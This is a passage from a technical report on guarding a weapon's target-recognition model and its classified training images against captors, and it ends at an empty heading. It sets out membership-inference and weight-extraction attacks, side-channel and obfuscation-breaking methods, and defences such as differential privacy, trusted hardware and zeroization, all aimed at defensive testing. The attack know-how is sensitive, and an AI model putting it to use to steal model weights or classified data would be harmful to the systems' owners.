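| Attacks | LiRA on all 64 copies, using the others as comparison models; IMIA on the weapon's own weights; any stronger attack published up to three months before the test |
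| Sample size | 500 planted images and 60 missions; across the copies, about 16,000 results for planted members and 1,920 for missions, with as many for non-members |
| Rate | For planted images, true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate; for missions, at 1% |
| Pass mark | Upper end of the 95% interval below 1% for planted images and below 10% for missions |
| Check on the weapon's own weights | 500 classified training images against 500 that the developer never used, at a 1% false-positive rate; a result far above the copies' means that they were not a fair stand-in |
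| Action on failure | No fielding; the developer changes the data or training and repeats the whole audit with new planted images |

Both pass marks allow a flag to be up to ten times as likely for a member as for a non-member. At that limit, if one candidate in 100 is a member, about nine in ten of a captor's flags would be wrong. A model trained in the ordinary way may well fail the audit on the planted images, because testers choose them to be easy to detect. An owner who finds this too strict can set a looser pass mark, but must do so before seeing the results.

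The unit of membership matters because, if testers remove one frame but leave its near-identical neighbours in the training data, the model hardly changes and the attack fails, although a captor might still detect the mission. A guarantee for single images also weakens for groups. An ε of 0.5 for each image becomes 10 for a mission of 20 images, which gives practically no protection. Testing whole missions leaves a small sample, so the table uses a false-positive rate of 1 percent for them. Testers should calculate the interval by resampling whole missions and whole planted images, since 32 results for the same image are not independent.

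The copies share nearly all their unclassified images, so the resulting figures will be somewhat high. They apply to a captor who already has most of the training set. Testers should report them alongside a corrected estimate and agree beforehand which of the two will decide acceptance.

If a model fails, the owner should not keep trying again with the same recipe, because a model with a 26 percent chance of passing has about a 60 percent chance of passing at least once in three tries. The owner should log every attempt for the same reason. Deleting the flagged images does not fix the problem either. Jebreel and Sánchez cite a study in which repeated runs of the same attack at a 0.1 percent false-positive rate shared fewer than 40 percent of the images they flagged.

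A weapon's owner should treat the membership-inference audit as a separate condition of acceptance, rather than as part of a combined score. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) describes a score for medical prediction models that combines resistance to membership inference with three other measures, such as how well the predicted probabilities match reality. Because the score is a weighted total, a model can make up for leaking its training data by doing well on the other measures. The scheme also rates membership inference by the accuracy of an attack that uses four comparison models, and accuracy is the average measure that Carlini and colleagues criticise.

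### Objections to the criterion

An audit with weak attacks can miss leakage. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences, four of them from peer-reviewed papers, using attacks adapted to each defence and aimed at planted records. They found about ten times more leakage than the original style of evaluation suggested. One defence randomised the model's probabilities but kept the classes in the same order, which confuses an attack that relies on probabilities but not one that uses only the predicted label. As in the reconstruction test, testers need a control. Here the control is a copy of the model that the developer has deliberately trained for too long, in which the attacks should find many members. The certificate should also carry a date, because attacks improve. Less than four years after LiRA appeared, IMIA was more than three times as effective in one setting.

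Non-members may also differ from members in ways unrelated to training. If the held-back images came from another camera, an attack could detect the camera and report a leak that doesn't exist. Unusually easy non-members can also hide a real leak. Randomly assigning each mission to the member or non-member set prevents these errors in the audit copies, because the two sets then differ only by chance. This does not help with the weapon's own weights, so testers should also run the attack used on those weights against a model trained on neither set. Any apparent members it finds there come from differences in the images.

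The audit's cost and secrecy problems are harder to avoid. The copies are trained on classified images, so on the cautious assumption adopted earlier, each copy is as secret as the weapon. The owner has 64 more files to guard and needs testers with clearance. It can train and attack the copies in the facility that already holds the images, and destroy them afterwards. An outside evaluator without clearance could still prepare unclassified planted images, toss the coins and judge the guesses, so that the developer does not judge its own results.

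An average can hide the records that leak most. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, found that the most exposed images in well-trained classifiers were often outliers, unlike the typical example of their class. In a weapon's training set, these could be the few pictures an agent took from an odd angle. Intelligence staff should name the records that worry them most, and testers should report each one separately. Thirty-two non-member results per record are too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, but testers can calculate an AUC from the two fitted curves, a measure that Jälkö and colleagues suggest for single records. In the earlier example, it is 0.92 for the launcher picture and 0.56 for the truck. The AUC can miss rare but confident identifications, so a low value is weaker evidence that a record is safe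 than a high value is that it leaks.

Finally, a secret can leak without anyone identifying a training record. Suppose the recogniser trained on 600 varied images of a foreign launcher from many missions. Removing any one image or mission would barely change the weights, so the attack fails and the model passes. The weights still contain enough of the launcher's heat pattern to recognise it, and a captor can find out that it is on the target list. Limiting the influence of any single record or mission does not prevent this, because training is meant to learn what the images have in common. The owner therefore needs separate pass marks for attacks that name the classes, invert the model or infer properties of the training set. When the launcher's signature is the secret, the model is safe only if it never trained on it.

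## Reducing what the model holds before it is fielded

Even a captor who defeats every protection on a munition can't recover data that never influenced its model. The owner can therefore limit the damage in advance by changing what the developer trains on or what the munition carries. The measures below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

### Dropping classes, images and names

If two of the example recogniser's twelve vehicle types never operate where the munition will fly, the developer can leave them out. This means retraining from the public base model, as with the nine-class export version, and the munition may then mistake a dropped vehicle for a similar one.

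Deciding which images the model can do without is harder. The 64 audit copies described earlier can help, because each collection mission's images went into a random half of them. Suppose copies trained with a given mission's images average 90.1 percent accuracy, copies trained without them average 90.0, and individual copies vary by about 0.4 points. The standard error of the difference is 0.1 points, so the mission adds little or nothing to overall accuracy. The developer should still check each class separately, since that mission may have supplied the only steep views of a launcher. Two missions that cover the same views can each look dispensable while the other remains, so the developer should confirm the choice by retraining without all the dropped missions at once.

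Replacing class names with codes does not reduce accuracy. The owner keeps the list of names at a ground station, and the munition reports a code such as "C07". This hides the names from a captor who only reads the files, but not from one who can run the naming trials described earlier.

### Rare and duplicated records

Ten nearly identical video frames of one courtyard push the model's weights in the same direction ten times in every pass over the training data. Removing all but one or two of them lowers accuracy only slightly, because the rest add almost no new information.

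Rare images are harder to protect, and good training practice doesn't solve the problem. In the November 2025 study mentioned in the previous section, Khalil and colleagues trained a network of about 770,000 weights on CIFAR-10. They then added regularisation, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Accuracy rose from 87.9 to 91.8 percent and the model was no longer badly overfitted, but the AUC of a membership attack fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. The images still exposed included a cat behind a red net and a truck with people riding on it, and the network relied on those odd details to classify them. The attacks were simple, so a likelihood-ratio attack would probably find more.

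For a developer who doesn't yet know which images are vulnerable, Khalil and colleagues suggest:

- careful tuning of regularisation and dropout
- training on altered copies of the images, such as rotated or rescaled ones
- starting with easy images and adding difficult ones later
- combining the predictions of several models.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, two common techniques did not weaken the attack much, if at all. Stopping training early made almost no difference, and label smoothing, which replaces firm labels with softer probabilities, strengthened the attack, raising its AUC to 0.67.

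Once the developer has identified the vulnerable images, it can retrain the model without them. Khalil and colleagues also propose blending a vulnerable image's scores with those of a typical member of its class when the model runs. That could protect an online service, but a captor with the weights can skip the blending.

Khalil and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model may have to memorise some unusual examples to reach its best accuracy, so excluding rare images could make it less accurate. They also leave open whether exclusion creates new risks. The owner should therefore exclude only the images that intelligence staff worry about most, retrain, and repeat the membership audit on the new model.

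### Synthetic and unclassified substitutes

A developer can replace classified photographs with simulated images or with unclassified photographs of the same vehicle. The main drawback is lower accuracy on real targets. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained radar recognisers on simulated images and reached almost 88 percent accuracy on the real MSTAR measurements. Shaya's networks, trained on real MSTAR images, reached 99.1 percent. Background clues in MSTAR probably explain little of this gap, because networks trained on the vehicles alone still reached 98.5 percent.

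Object detectors trained on synthetic images also often do significantly worse on real ones, according to the review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026). Thermal images add a further problem because rendering software handles heat dissipation, sensor noise and the compression of the temperature range differently from real thermal sensors, as *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) explains. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) lists the usual remedies, which are to mix real images into the training set or to fine-tune on them. The example recogniser's developer could use the 34,000 unclassified images for this and simulate only the classified part.

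Training on simulated images keeps the classified photographs out of the model but may still reveal what they showed. To simulate a foreign launcher, engineers need to know which parts of it are hot. If they take that from classified measurements, the simulated images pass the secret heat signature into the model's weights, and a captor learns more the more accurate the simulator is. Image generators fine-tuned on the classified pictures can also copy them, as noted earlier. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) tests generators with a differential-privacy guarantee, which limits such copying. One earlier method it cites reached only 51 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

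### Training a smaller model on the classified one's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer could train the teacher on all 40,000 images and keep it in the classified facility. The student would be trained on unclassified images that the teacher had scored, and only the student would go into the munition.

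A student model can leak information about the classified images its teacher was trained on, even though the student never processes them. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) removed duplicates from CIFAR-10, trained teachers on 30,000 of the remaining images and trained students on 14,725 others. They then adapted the likelihood-ratio attack to infer from a student which images its teacher had been trained on. On average, the attack worked less well on students than on teachers, but for many images it worked nearly as well.

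The leak passes through the teacher's scores for other images. In one case, a teacher trained on a photograph of a red parrot, labelled as a bird, gave different "bird" scores to other reddish images than a teacher trained without it, though most of those images showed no bird. From the predictions on ten such images, an attacker could tell with 73 percent accuracy whether the parrot had been in the training set. Similarly, a classified picture of a launcher with an unusual hot spot could raise the launcher score of an unclassified truck with a similar hot spot, and the student would learn that score.

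A distilled student can't reveal more about the teacher's training data than the teacher would. Jagielski and colleagues recommend removing images that appear in both training sets and suggest training the teacher with differential privacy. The student's own training images don't get this protection, so they should all be unclassified.

Distillation often reduces accuracy only slightly, and some developers use it to improve accuracy. But the student model still learns the launcher's signature. A much smaller network may also be easier to copy through power measurements, which matters if the weights are among the secrets to be protected.

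### Training with differential privacy

The membership audit used differential privacy as a yardstick. A developer can also build the guarantee into training, usually with a method called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each training step has four parts:

1. The developer's software draws a random batch of images.
2. For each image, it calculates the gradient, a list of the changes to the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that image.
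3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit C, the software scales it down to C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise, divides by the batch size and uses the result to change the weights.

As a formula, for a batch of B images,

update = (clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + … + clip(g_B) + noise) / B

Suppose a model has two weights and the clipping threshold C is 1. An image's gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, is unchanged. Clipping limits the influence of an unusual image, and the noise hides the influence that remains. The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on the amount of noise, the share of the dataset in each batch and the number of training steps (*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, 2022).

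The noise makes training harder because it is added to every weight. With batches of 1,000, C at 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, each weight in the update receives noise of about 0.001. Across 10 million weights, the noise has a length of about 3.2 (√10,000,000 / 1,000), while the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 1. Training still works because the noise partly cancels out over many steps. If the developer trained only the 3,084 numbers in the final layer, the noise would have a length of about 0.06, but the model could learn less.

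Three recent studies measured how much performance image models lose when trained with differential privacy. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) used medical images, including a set of 35,126 eye scans, close in size to the example recogniser's training set. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compared starting points for chest X-ray classifiers. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) used everyday photographs. All results in the table are percentages. The medical studies report AUC, where 50 is equivalent to guessing, and the last row gives accuracy.

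| Task and starting point | Source | ε = 1 | ε = 8 or 9 | No differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye scans, from scratch | Mokhtari and colleagues | 55 | 58 | 62 |
| Eye scans, from a model trained on public photographs | Mokhtari and colleagues | 69 | 81 | 84 |
| Chest X-rays, from a model trained on public photographs | Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | 67 | 73 | 85 |
| Chest X-rays, from a model trained on other chest X-rays | Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | 82 | 83 | 87 |
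| CIFAR-100 photographs, from a model trained on public photographs | Hudişteanu and colleagues | – | 84 | 91 |

The choice of pretraining data matters most when the privacy guarantee is strict. On the smallest X-ray set, with 12,000 training images, the AUC at an ε of 1 was 90.5 when the model was pretrained on other X-rays and 59.4 when it was pretrained on photographs. The example recogniser's developer could train conventionally on the 34,000 unclassified infrared images, then apply differential privacy only while fine-tuning on the 6,000 classified ones, though the guarantee would cover only the classified images. None of these studies tested infrared images of vehicles or a sensitive set as small as 6,000 images, so the owner would have to measure the loss in performance.

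Good results on everyday photographs are a poor guide to that loss. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) cites a model that first trained on a much larger image collection and then reached 81.1 percent on ImageNet, a large public photograph set, at an ε of 1. Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 38.1 percent from scratch at an ε of 8. Mokhtari and colleagues found that several techniques that help on CIFAR-10 did not help with the eye scans.

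An owner should also check what a privacy guarantee covers. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 1 without pretraining, far above earlier results. The method protects the images but treats the labels as public, and a weapon's labels are its target list. It also adds noise only to the network's outputs, although the update to each weight also depends on the image through the earlier layers. A specialist should therefore check the proof before anyone relies on it for classified data. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that mistakes in such proofs are easy to make.

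A guarantee for single images also does little to protect a whole mission. The developer could clip each mission's combined gradient instead, but with only 60 missions the same noise would have a length of about 53 against a useful signal of at most 1. Protecting whole missions is therefore probably infeasible for a network of 10 million weights, though it may be feasible for the final layer alone.

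### Loading a model for one mission

Munitions can sit in storage without a target recogniser. Shortly before launch, the crew loads a model that covers only the classes the mission needs. A captor who raids the depot finds no weights, and one who recovers a crashed munition gets a model that recognises only a few types of target. But the munition will ignore or misidentify any vehicle the planners didn't expect.

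The protection weakens as the captor collects more units. Suppose each mission uses four of the twelve classes, chosen at random. One captured unit reveals four classes, but five units from different missions reveal about ten on average, and ten units reveal nearly all. Loading only the classes a mission needs gives better protection to classes that are rarely used. If one mission in 50 uses the launcher class, a captor with 30 units has about a 45 percent chance of finding it. If every munition carries that class, the captor is nearly certain to find it.

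As with the export version, the developer has to train each mission's model separately from the public base. There are 495 ways to choose four classes from twelve, so the owner would prepare and test a handful of fixed packages. The loading equipment also becomes a target, because it may hold every package and operate close to the front. Testers should apply the storage checks to it as well as to the munition.

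### Removing data after training

Sometimes a developer learns after training that an image should not have been in the training set. Machine unlearning tries to remove the image's influence by adjusting the finished model. The safe alternative is to retrain without the image. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) describes retraining as accurate but impractical for deep networks. That objection is weak for a small weapon recogniser, which would take about three hours to retrain at the rate assumed for the audit copies.

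The evidence for unlearning is mixed. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports that after its method removed a class, a membership attack classified 99 percent of that class's images as never having been in the training set. But the attack relied on the model's confidence, which falls for a removed class even if other traces remain. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) tested five unlearning methods on six datasets and found that removal can make the remaining training data easier to identify. Their attack compares the model's predictions before and after removal, and can sort images into removed, retained and never used. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) argues that access to both versions of the model gives an attacker an advantage.

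A captor who holds munitions from before and after the correction can compare the two models, as with any other update. Retraining doesn't prevent this, because the old model still contains the image. The owner should withdraw the old version from as many units as possible and treat the image as exposed if a captor already holds one.

### Three measures applied to the example recogniser

The table applies three of these measures to the earlier disclosure table. As in the export example, it assumes that three of the twelve vehicles appear only in classified images.

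| Row of the disclosure table | Retrain on nine classes, without the classified images | Fine-tune on the classified images with differential privacy | Load a separately trained four-class model before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Captor gets a nine-class recogniser | Captor gets a twelve-class recogniser, probably a less accurate one | Captor gets a four-class recogniser |
| Class names | Nine remain | No change | Four remain per captured mission |
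| Make-up of the training set | Only the unclassified images can leave traces | Little change | Only the images behind the four classes can leave traces |
| Infrared signature of a foreign vehicle | Gone for the three vehicles | No change | Gone for vehicles that are not loaded |
| Existence of a particular classified image | Gone for all 6,000 | Limited by ε, for single images | Gone for images used only in other packages |

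None of the three affects the preprocessing constants, the stored maps or the logs. Crews could also load a new reporting threshold with each mission's model.

Differential privacy changes mainly the last row and has a substantial downside. It makes most sense when the classified images show publicly known vehicles and the owner needs to hide only that the images were taken. If the vehicles themselves are secret, the nine-class model protects more and is simpler to check. The owner could use it by default and keep a twelve-class model for the few missions that search for the other three vehicles. On those missions, only the protections on the device would keep a captor from learning about the three vehicles.

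## Choosing on-device protections and scoping their tests

When a mission needs the twelve-class recogniser, its owner depends on engineering in the munition to keep the weights from a captor. Anti-tamper work has four aims, which a Department of Defense website defines in a line each:

- **Deter:** discourage somebody from trying to exploit the system.
- **Impede:** delay the attempt.
- **Detect:** identify a tamper event.
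- **Respond:** take an action or impose a penalty after detecting one.

After capture, most of the benefit comes from delay and automatic erasure. The risk of losing spare parts can deter a foreign buyer, but not a state laboratory ordered to open a munition. Detection helps only if the device reacts on its own.

### Secure boot, encrypted storage and keys in hardware

With secure boot, the chip checks a digital signature on the first program it loads, using a key fixed in the silicon. That program checks the next one, and so on until the recogniser starts, so a captor can't simply install software that copies out the weights. Secure boot adds no mass and only a short delay at power-on. The main burden is guarding the signing key for as long as the munition is in service. Secure boot doesn't conceal the stored weights, so a captor can still copy them from the storage chip. A flaw in the genuine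 software may also give the captor control after startup.

Encrypted storage protects the model if a captor copies the storage chip, as long as the key is somewhere the captor can't read. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) describes a strong arrangement. The manufacturer builds a different private key into each processor, in circuits that software can't read. The developer encrypts the model with a second key, then encrypts that key separately for each device. A captor who extracts one processor's private key gets the current model, which is the same in every unit, but can't use that key to decrypt the next version in other munitions.

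Naskar also tested how exposed a model is once the device has decrypted it. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, from the same family as the modules in Russian drones, administrator rights were enough to copy every weight of three networks from memory. The main processor and AI accelerator on such modules share memory, so a program with enough privileges can read the weights the accelerator uses. Secure boot makes those privileges harder to get.

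Naskar proposes a circuit that decrypts weights 64 bytes at a time as they enter the accelerator, so that shared memory holds only encrypted data. The projected overhead is 1.6 percent of memory bandwidth. Encrypting in 4,096-byte pages instead can make a chip fetch up to 32 times as much data for small layers. Naskar modelled the circuit but did not build it, and a developer who buys commercial modules could not add it. The design also does not address attackers who open the chip, induce faults or measure its emissions, all of which a state laboratory may try.

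### Trusted execution environments

Estimates of how much a trusted execution environment slows a model range from about 20 percent to a factor of 50, because they use different baselines. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gives the higher figure, which applies when a model moves from an unprotected AI accelerator to a slower protected processor. A recogniser that takes 20 milliseconds per image would then need a second, and a munition diving at 30 metres a second would travel 30 metres in that time. A much smaller network, such as the Thales one, might still be fast enough.

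Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, studied a newer Arm feature that isolates a whole virtual machine. They compared protected and unprotected software on the same processor, with no accelerator. Eight models needed 17 to 22 percent more instructions when protected. For a 9 MB image classifier, close in size to the example recogniser, the count rose from 87.8 million to 105.9 million. No compatible hardware existed at the time, so the team used Arm's simulator, which counts instructions but can't measure time reliably.

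Memory can also be a problem. Abdollahi and colleagues note that one common system for TrustZone, Arm's older environment, offers only 32 MB. They gave their 9 MB classifier a 300 MB virtual machine to hold the model, its libraries and its working data, so a developer using TrustZone would have to write a program that uses much less memory.

Hiding the weights may do little to protect the training data. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a membership attack on the 9 MB classifier was right 71.8 percent of the time with full access and 68.9 percent with only the predicted labels. Across all the experiments, accuracy fell by an average of 8.3 points, and the drop tended to be larger for models with more classes. A twelve-class recogniser is closer to the CIFAR-10 case, so its drop may also be small.

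The study leaves out physical and side-channel attacks, but cites attacks that recovered weights and input data from protected networks by observing encrypted memory. Its design also relies on a remote developer who checks the protected environment before sending the model. A munition in flight can't contact its developer, though the crew's loading equipment could make the same check just before launch.

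### Splitting a model between protected and open hardware

To regain speed, some designs protect only part of the model and run the rest on the open accelerator. Zhang and colleagues tested five such designs against an attacker who knows the public base model. The attacker copies the exposed weights, uses public weights in place of the protected ones, and trains the result on the device's outputs for a few images, fewer than 1 percent of the training set. The table gives the copies' accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a common image network.

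| What the protected environment holds | Accuracy of the attacker's copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% |
| The first four layers | 93.9% |
| A random fifth of the layers, with the rest multiplied by a secret number | 92.6% |
| The ReLU steps, with disguised weights outside | 91.6% |
| The largest 1% of the weights | 89.9% |
| The final layer | 87.6% |
| Private additions, trained separately from a public model | 31.4% |
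| The whole model | 19.9% |

The five partial designs fail because developers fine-tune the whole model before splitting it, so the private data has already changed weights throughout the model. Zhang and colleagues propose TEESlice, which splits the model before training on private data. The developer leaves a public model unchanged and trains small private additions, similar to LoRA adapters, that stay in the protected environment. The team reports no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier split designs.

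The 19.9 percent figure for full protection depends on the limit on queries. A captor has no such limit, so the protection is weaker than the table shows. Testers also can't assume that a setting that is safe for one model is safe for another. For one network, matching full protection by shielding the last layers required shielding all of the computation for two datasets but only 39 percent for two others.

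### Disguised weights and obfuscated code

Some split designs disguise the weights they leave exposed. Suppose fine-tuning changed a column of public weights from 2, 4 and 6 to 2.1, 4.0 and 5.9. The developer multiplies the column by a secret factor of 3 and moves it elsewhere in the layer, so the accelerator holds 6.3, 12.0 and 17.7. The ratios between these numbers are still close to those in the public column, so a captor can match the two.

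An attack called ArrowMatch does this matching for language models. ArrowCloak, a defence against it, adds a secret vector to the columns so that they no longer point in the same direction as the public ones. In August, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke ArrowCloak. In September, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presented a systematic attack on a family of disguises and proposed two additions meant to close the gaps.

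*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) identifies a different flaw. Many schemes reuse the same secret numbers to save time, and an attacker can exploit the repetition by combining several queries. *Amulet* (2025) claims a mathematical proof that its disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. An owner should ask a specialist to check any such proof, and should not rely on a disguise without one for more than a few months.

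TSQP, a scheme for 8-bit networks, is a closer match for the example recogniser. According to *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (2026), it keeps the scaling factors in the protected environment and runs the 8-bit arithmetic outside. Li and colleagues' decompiler had to estimate missing factors and still reached 72 percent fidelity, so hiding the factors slows a captor but does not make the exposed integers useless.

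Code obfuscation rewrites a program to make it harder for people and analysis tools to follow, which usually slows the program down. It can make the reporting threshold or the pixel scaling take longer to find. It protects the network less, because Wu and colleagues' tool never reads the instructions.

### Physical measurements, tamper sensors and zeroization

Protecting a model against power and electromagnetic measurements slows inference considerably. Kurian and colleagues' method, which switches at random between several versions of a layer, made inference 2.6 to 5.6 times slower. When they protected only the first two layers of an image network, its file grew by 4 percent, but the time per image rose from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds. A munition that processes 20 images a second has only 50 milliseconds for each. The method also left leakage in the first layer of a small network almost unchanged,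 probably because that layer leaks the input image.

Tamper sensors detect signs that somebody is opening the device, such as light, a cut wire or an unusual voltage. They need power throughout storage, so they add a battery as well as an enclosure, and the extra weight reduces range or explosive payload. They also raise false alarms. If a sensor wrongly erases the model in 0.1 percent of stored munitions each year, a stockpile of 10,000 loses about 100 recognisers in ten years. The academic studies measure speed and memory, so a developer needs suppliers' quotes for weight and price.

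Zeroization is faster when the device erases a 32-byte key instead of the 10 MB file it unlocks. A simple version needs no sensor. The crew loads the key before launch into memory that loses its contents without power, and the munition erases it when a mission timer expires. Someone who raids the depot finds no key, and anyone trying to recover it from a wreck must get there before the power fails or the timer runs out.

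Testing can rarely show that key erasure is reliable enough to protect a large group of captured units. If erasure fails in 5 percent of recovered units, a captor with thirty units has a 79 percent chance of finding at least one key. Bringing that chance below 10 percent requires a failure rate under 0.35 percent, and testers need about 855 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident of that rate. They can run that many on a bench, but crash trials destroy munitions, and ten without a failure would still be consistent, at the same confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. Unless the owner has much better evidence, it should keep the cautious assumption that at least one captured unit retains its key.

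### What remains uncovered

The table shows whether each protection covers the four ways to get at the model.

| Protection | Copying files | Reading memory | Measuring power or emissions | Querying through the camera | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | No | Partly, by blocking altered software | No | No | Key management |
| Encrypted storage with a key in hardware | Yes | No | No | No | About 0.2 seconds per flight |
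| Decryption inside the accelerator | Yes | Yes | No | No | A new chip |
| Whole model in a trusted execution environment | Yes, with encrypted storage | Yes, unless the environment has a flaw | No | No | Up to 50 times slower than an open accelerator |
| Split model, fine-tuned before the split | Little | Little | No | No | Speed, depending on the share protected |
| Split model with separately trained private additions | Yes, with encrypted storage | Yes, for the additions | No | No | Less than other split designs; training must follow the split |
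| Obfuscated code | Delay only | Delay only | No | No | Some speed |
| Several versions of each layer | No | No | Partly | No | 2.6 to 5.6 times slower |
| Zeroization, with or without sensors | If it triggers | If it triggers | If it triggers | If it triggers | False alarms; sensors add a battery and an enclosure |

Only zeroization stops a captor from querying the recogniser. If it fails, the captor can keep querying for as long as the munition's electronics last, and can identify its classes, train a substitute and try some membership attacks even if every other protection holds. Developers also need to encrypt the stored maps, logs and preprocessing constants, which remain readable if only the weights file is encrypted.

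### How a US programme scopes the tests

The US Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), the directive that governs this work, bases protection on the consequences of a secret being compromised and on the system's expected exposure. It calls for "cost-effective, risk-based protections" and for anti-tamper "when warranted". It applies to foreign sales as well as American units. Each military department must evaluate its anti-tamper measures independently of the programme that built them.

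The anti-tamper plan is an appendix to the program protection plan, which sets out how a programme protects its critical information. The anti-tamper plan covers the critical elements, the chosen protections, how evaluators will check them and how the programme manages its keys. AcqNotes, a reference website for acquisition staff, adds that the program protection plan should say how long the measures are meant to delay an opponent and what a redesign would cost after a compromise. For the example recogniser, the intended delay is set by comparing how long the captor needs with how long the owner needs to replace the recogniser.

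According to AcqNotes, programmes verify anti-tamper measures in both developmental and operational testing, on actual or representative components. Developmental tests check a design against its specification, so they suit laboratory attacks on the recogniser's module. Operational tests check a weapon under realistic conditions, so they can show whether tired crews load the key correctly, whether a hard landing triggers erasure and how many munitions a false alarm disables.

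The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out operational testing for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its list of things to evaluate in a model includes security and performance under adversarial attack, but not model extraction. The manual excludes generative AI, so it would not cover an adapted language model on a ground station.

Test manuals state what programmes must do and guidebooks explain how, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The Department of Defense (2025) published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and a guidebook for autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) in September. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reported a new manual on cyber testing in March. A planner should write extraction and training-data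 tests into the programme's test strategy, because a programme could follow the anti-tamper rules and the AI rules separately without including these tests under either.

Manual 5000.101 requires programmes to keep test images apart from training images, and some of the test images may come from the same population as the training images. Those test images can serve as the unseen images in the reconstruction and membership tests. The manual's separate "independent test dataset" is a worse choice because it includes unfamiliar conditions by design, and an attack might detect those conditions instead of membership.

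Congress has been more specific about weights. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, is part of the annual defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to create a security framework for its AI systems and impose the resulting practices on contractors. The framework's coverage includes model weights and training data, and the risks it addresses include theft and tampering. Security must be proportional to the damage that theft or tampering would do, and the Pentagon must weigh it against slower development.

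An update to Congress on Section 1513 was due in mid-June 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), according to a machine-generated summary, required a wider AI security policy by the same date and a report on threats by 31 August. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes that policy as an extension of existing cybersecurity frameworks. Until contract rules settle the details, a contract can list the weights and training data by name.

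### A sample scope for the example recogniser

A test needs limits on hours, skills, hardware and starting knowledge, and a rule for when to stop. The illustrative figures below assume that the owner replaces the model and its threshold every quarter, so protections have to hold for about 11 weeks.

| Work | People and time | Hardware | What testers know at the start | When they stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
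| Files, memory and software keys | 2 embedded-software engineers, 11 weeks (880 hours) | 2 complete munitions, one with protections off | Design documents, but no keys | Weights recovered, or 11 weeks |
| Keys in hardware | 2 hardware specialists, 11 weeks (880 hours) | 16 production modules, all expendable | Design documents, after practice on bought modules | Key recovered, all modules used, or 11 weeks |
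| Zeroization | 2 engineers, 4 weeks (320 hours) | 10 munitions for crash trials, 2 modules for 855 bench trials | Full design | First failure, or all trials finished |
| Power and emissions | 2 specialists, 6 weeks (480 hours) | 3 production modules | Architecture, and correct weights for earlier layers | Weights recovered from a deep layer, or 6 weeks |
| Substitute trained on answers | 1 machine-learning engineer, 3 weeks (120 hours) | 1 of the complete munitions | Public base model and images a captor could collect | More images no longer raise fidelity, or 3 weeks |
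| Target list and sensor | 2 analysts, 3 weeks (240 hours) | The same munition | Weights and code, but no documentation | Written answers due after 3 weeks |
| Reconstruction, with and without the base model | 2 cleared machine-learning engineers, 6 weeks (480 hours) | None | Weights, base model and training settings | All planned runs finished |
| Membership audit | 1 cleared machine-learning engineer, 4 weeks (160 hours) | None | As the acceptance criterion specifies | All 64 copies scored |

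The work totals 3,560 hours, or about two person-years, and uses 12 munitions and 21 modules. The testers do the work on power and emissions only if they have failed to get the weights from files, memory or keys. They test the target list and training data in any case.

With sixteen modules, testers have an 81 percent chance of finding a weakness that works once in ten attempts. Commercial modules cost a few hundred dollars each, so testers can afford to use expendable ones, provided these have the production settings and keys.

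A captor with ten staff working for two years has about ten times as many hours as these testers. Design documents make up part of the difference by saving the testers months of reverse engineering. A pass still supports only a limited claim, such as "four engineers with the design documents did not recover the weights in 11 weeks". If the owner replaced the model only once a year, the same result would be too weak to accept.

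Testers who succeed early should record the date and hand over their method. The developer then fixes the fault, and the test starts again, timed from zero. Otherwise a programme may report one weakness and assume there are no others.

### Whether cheap drones are worth protecting

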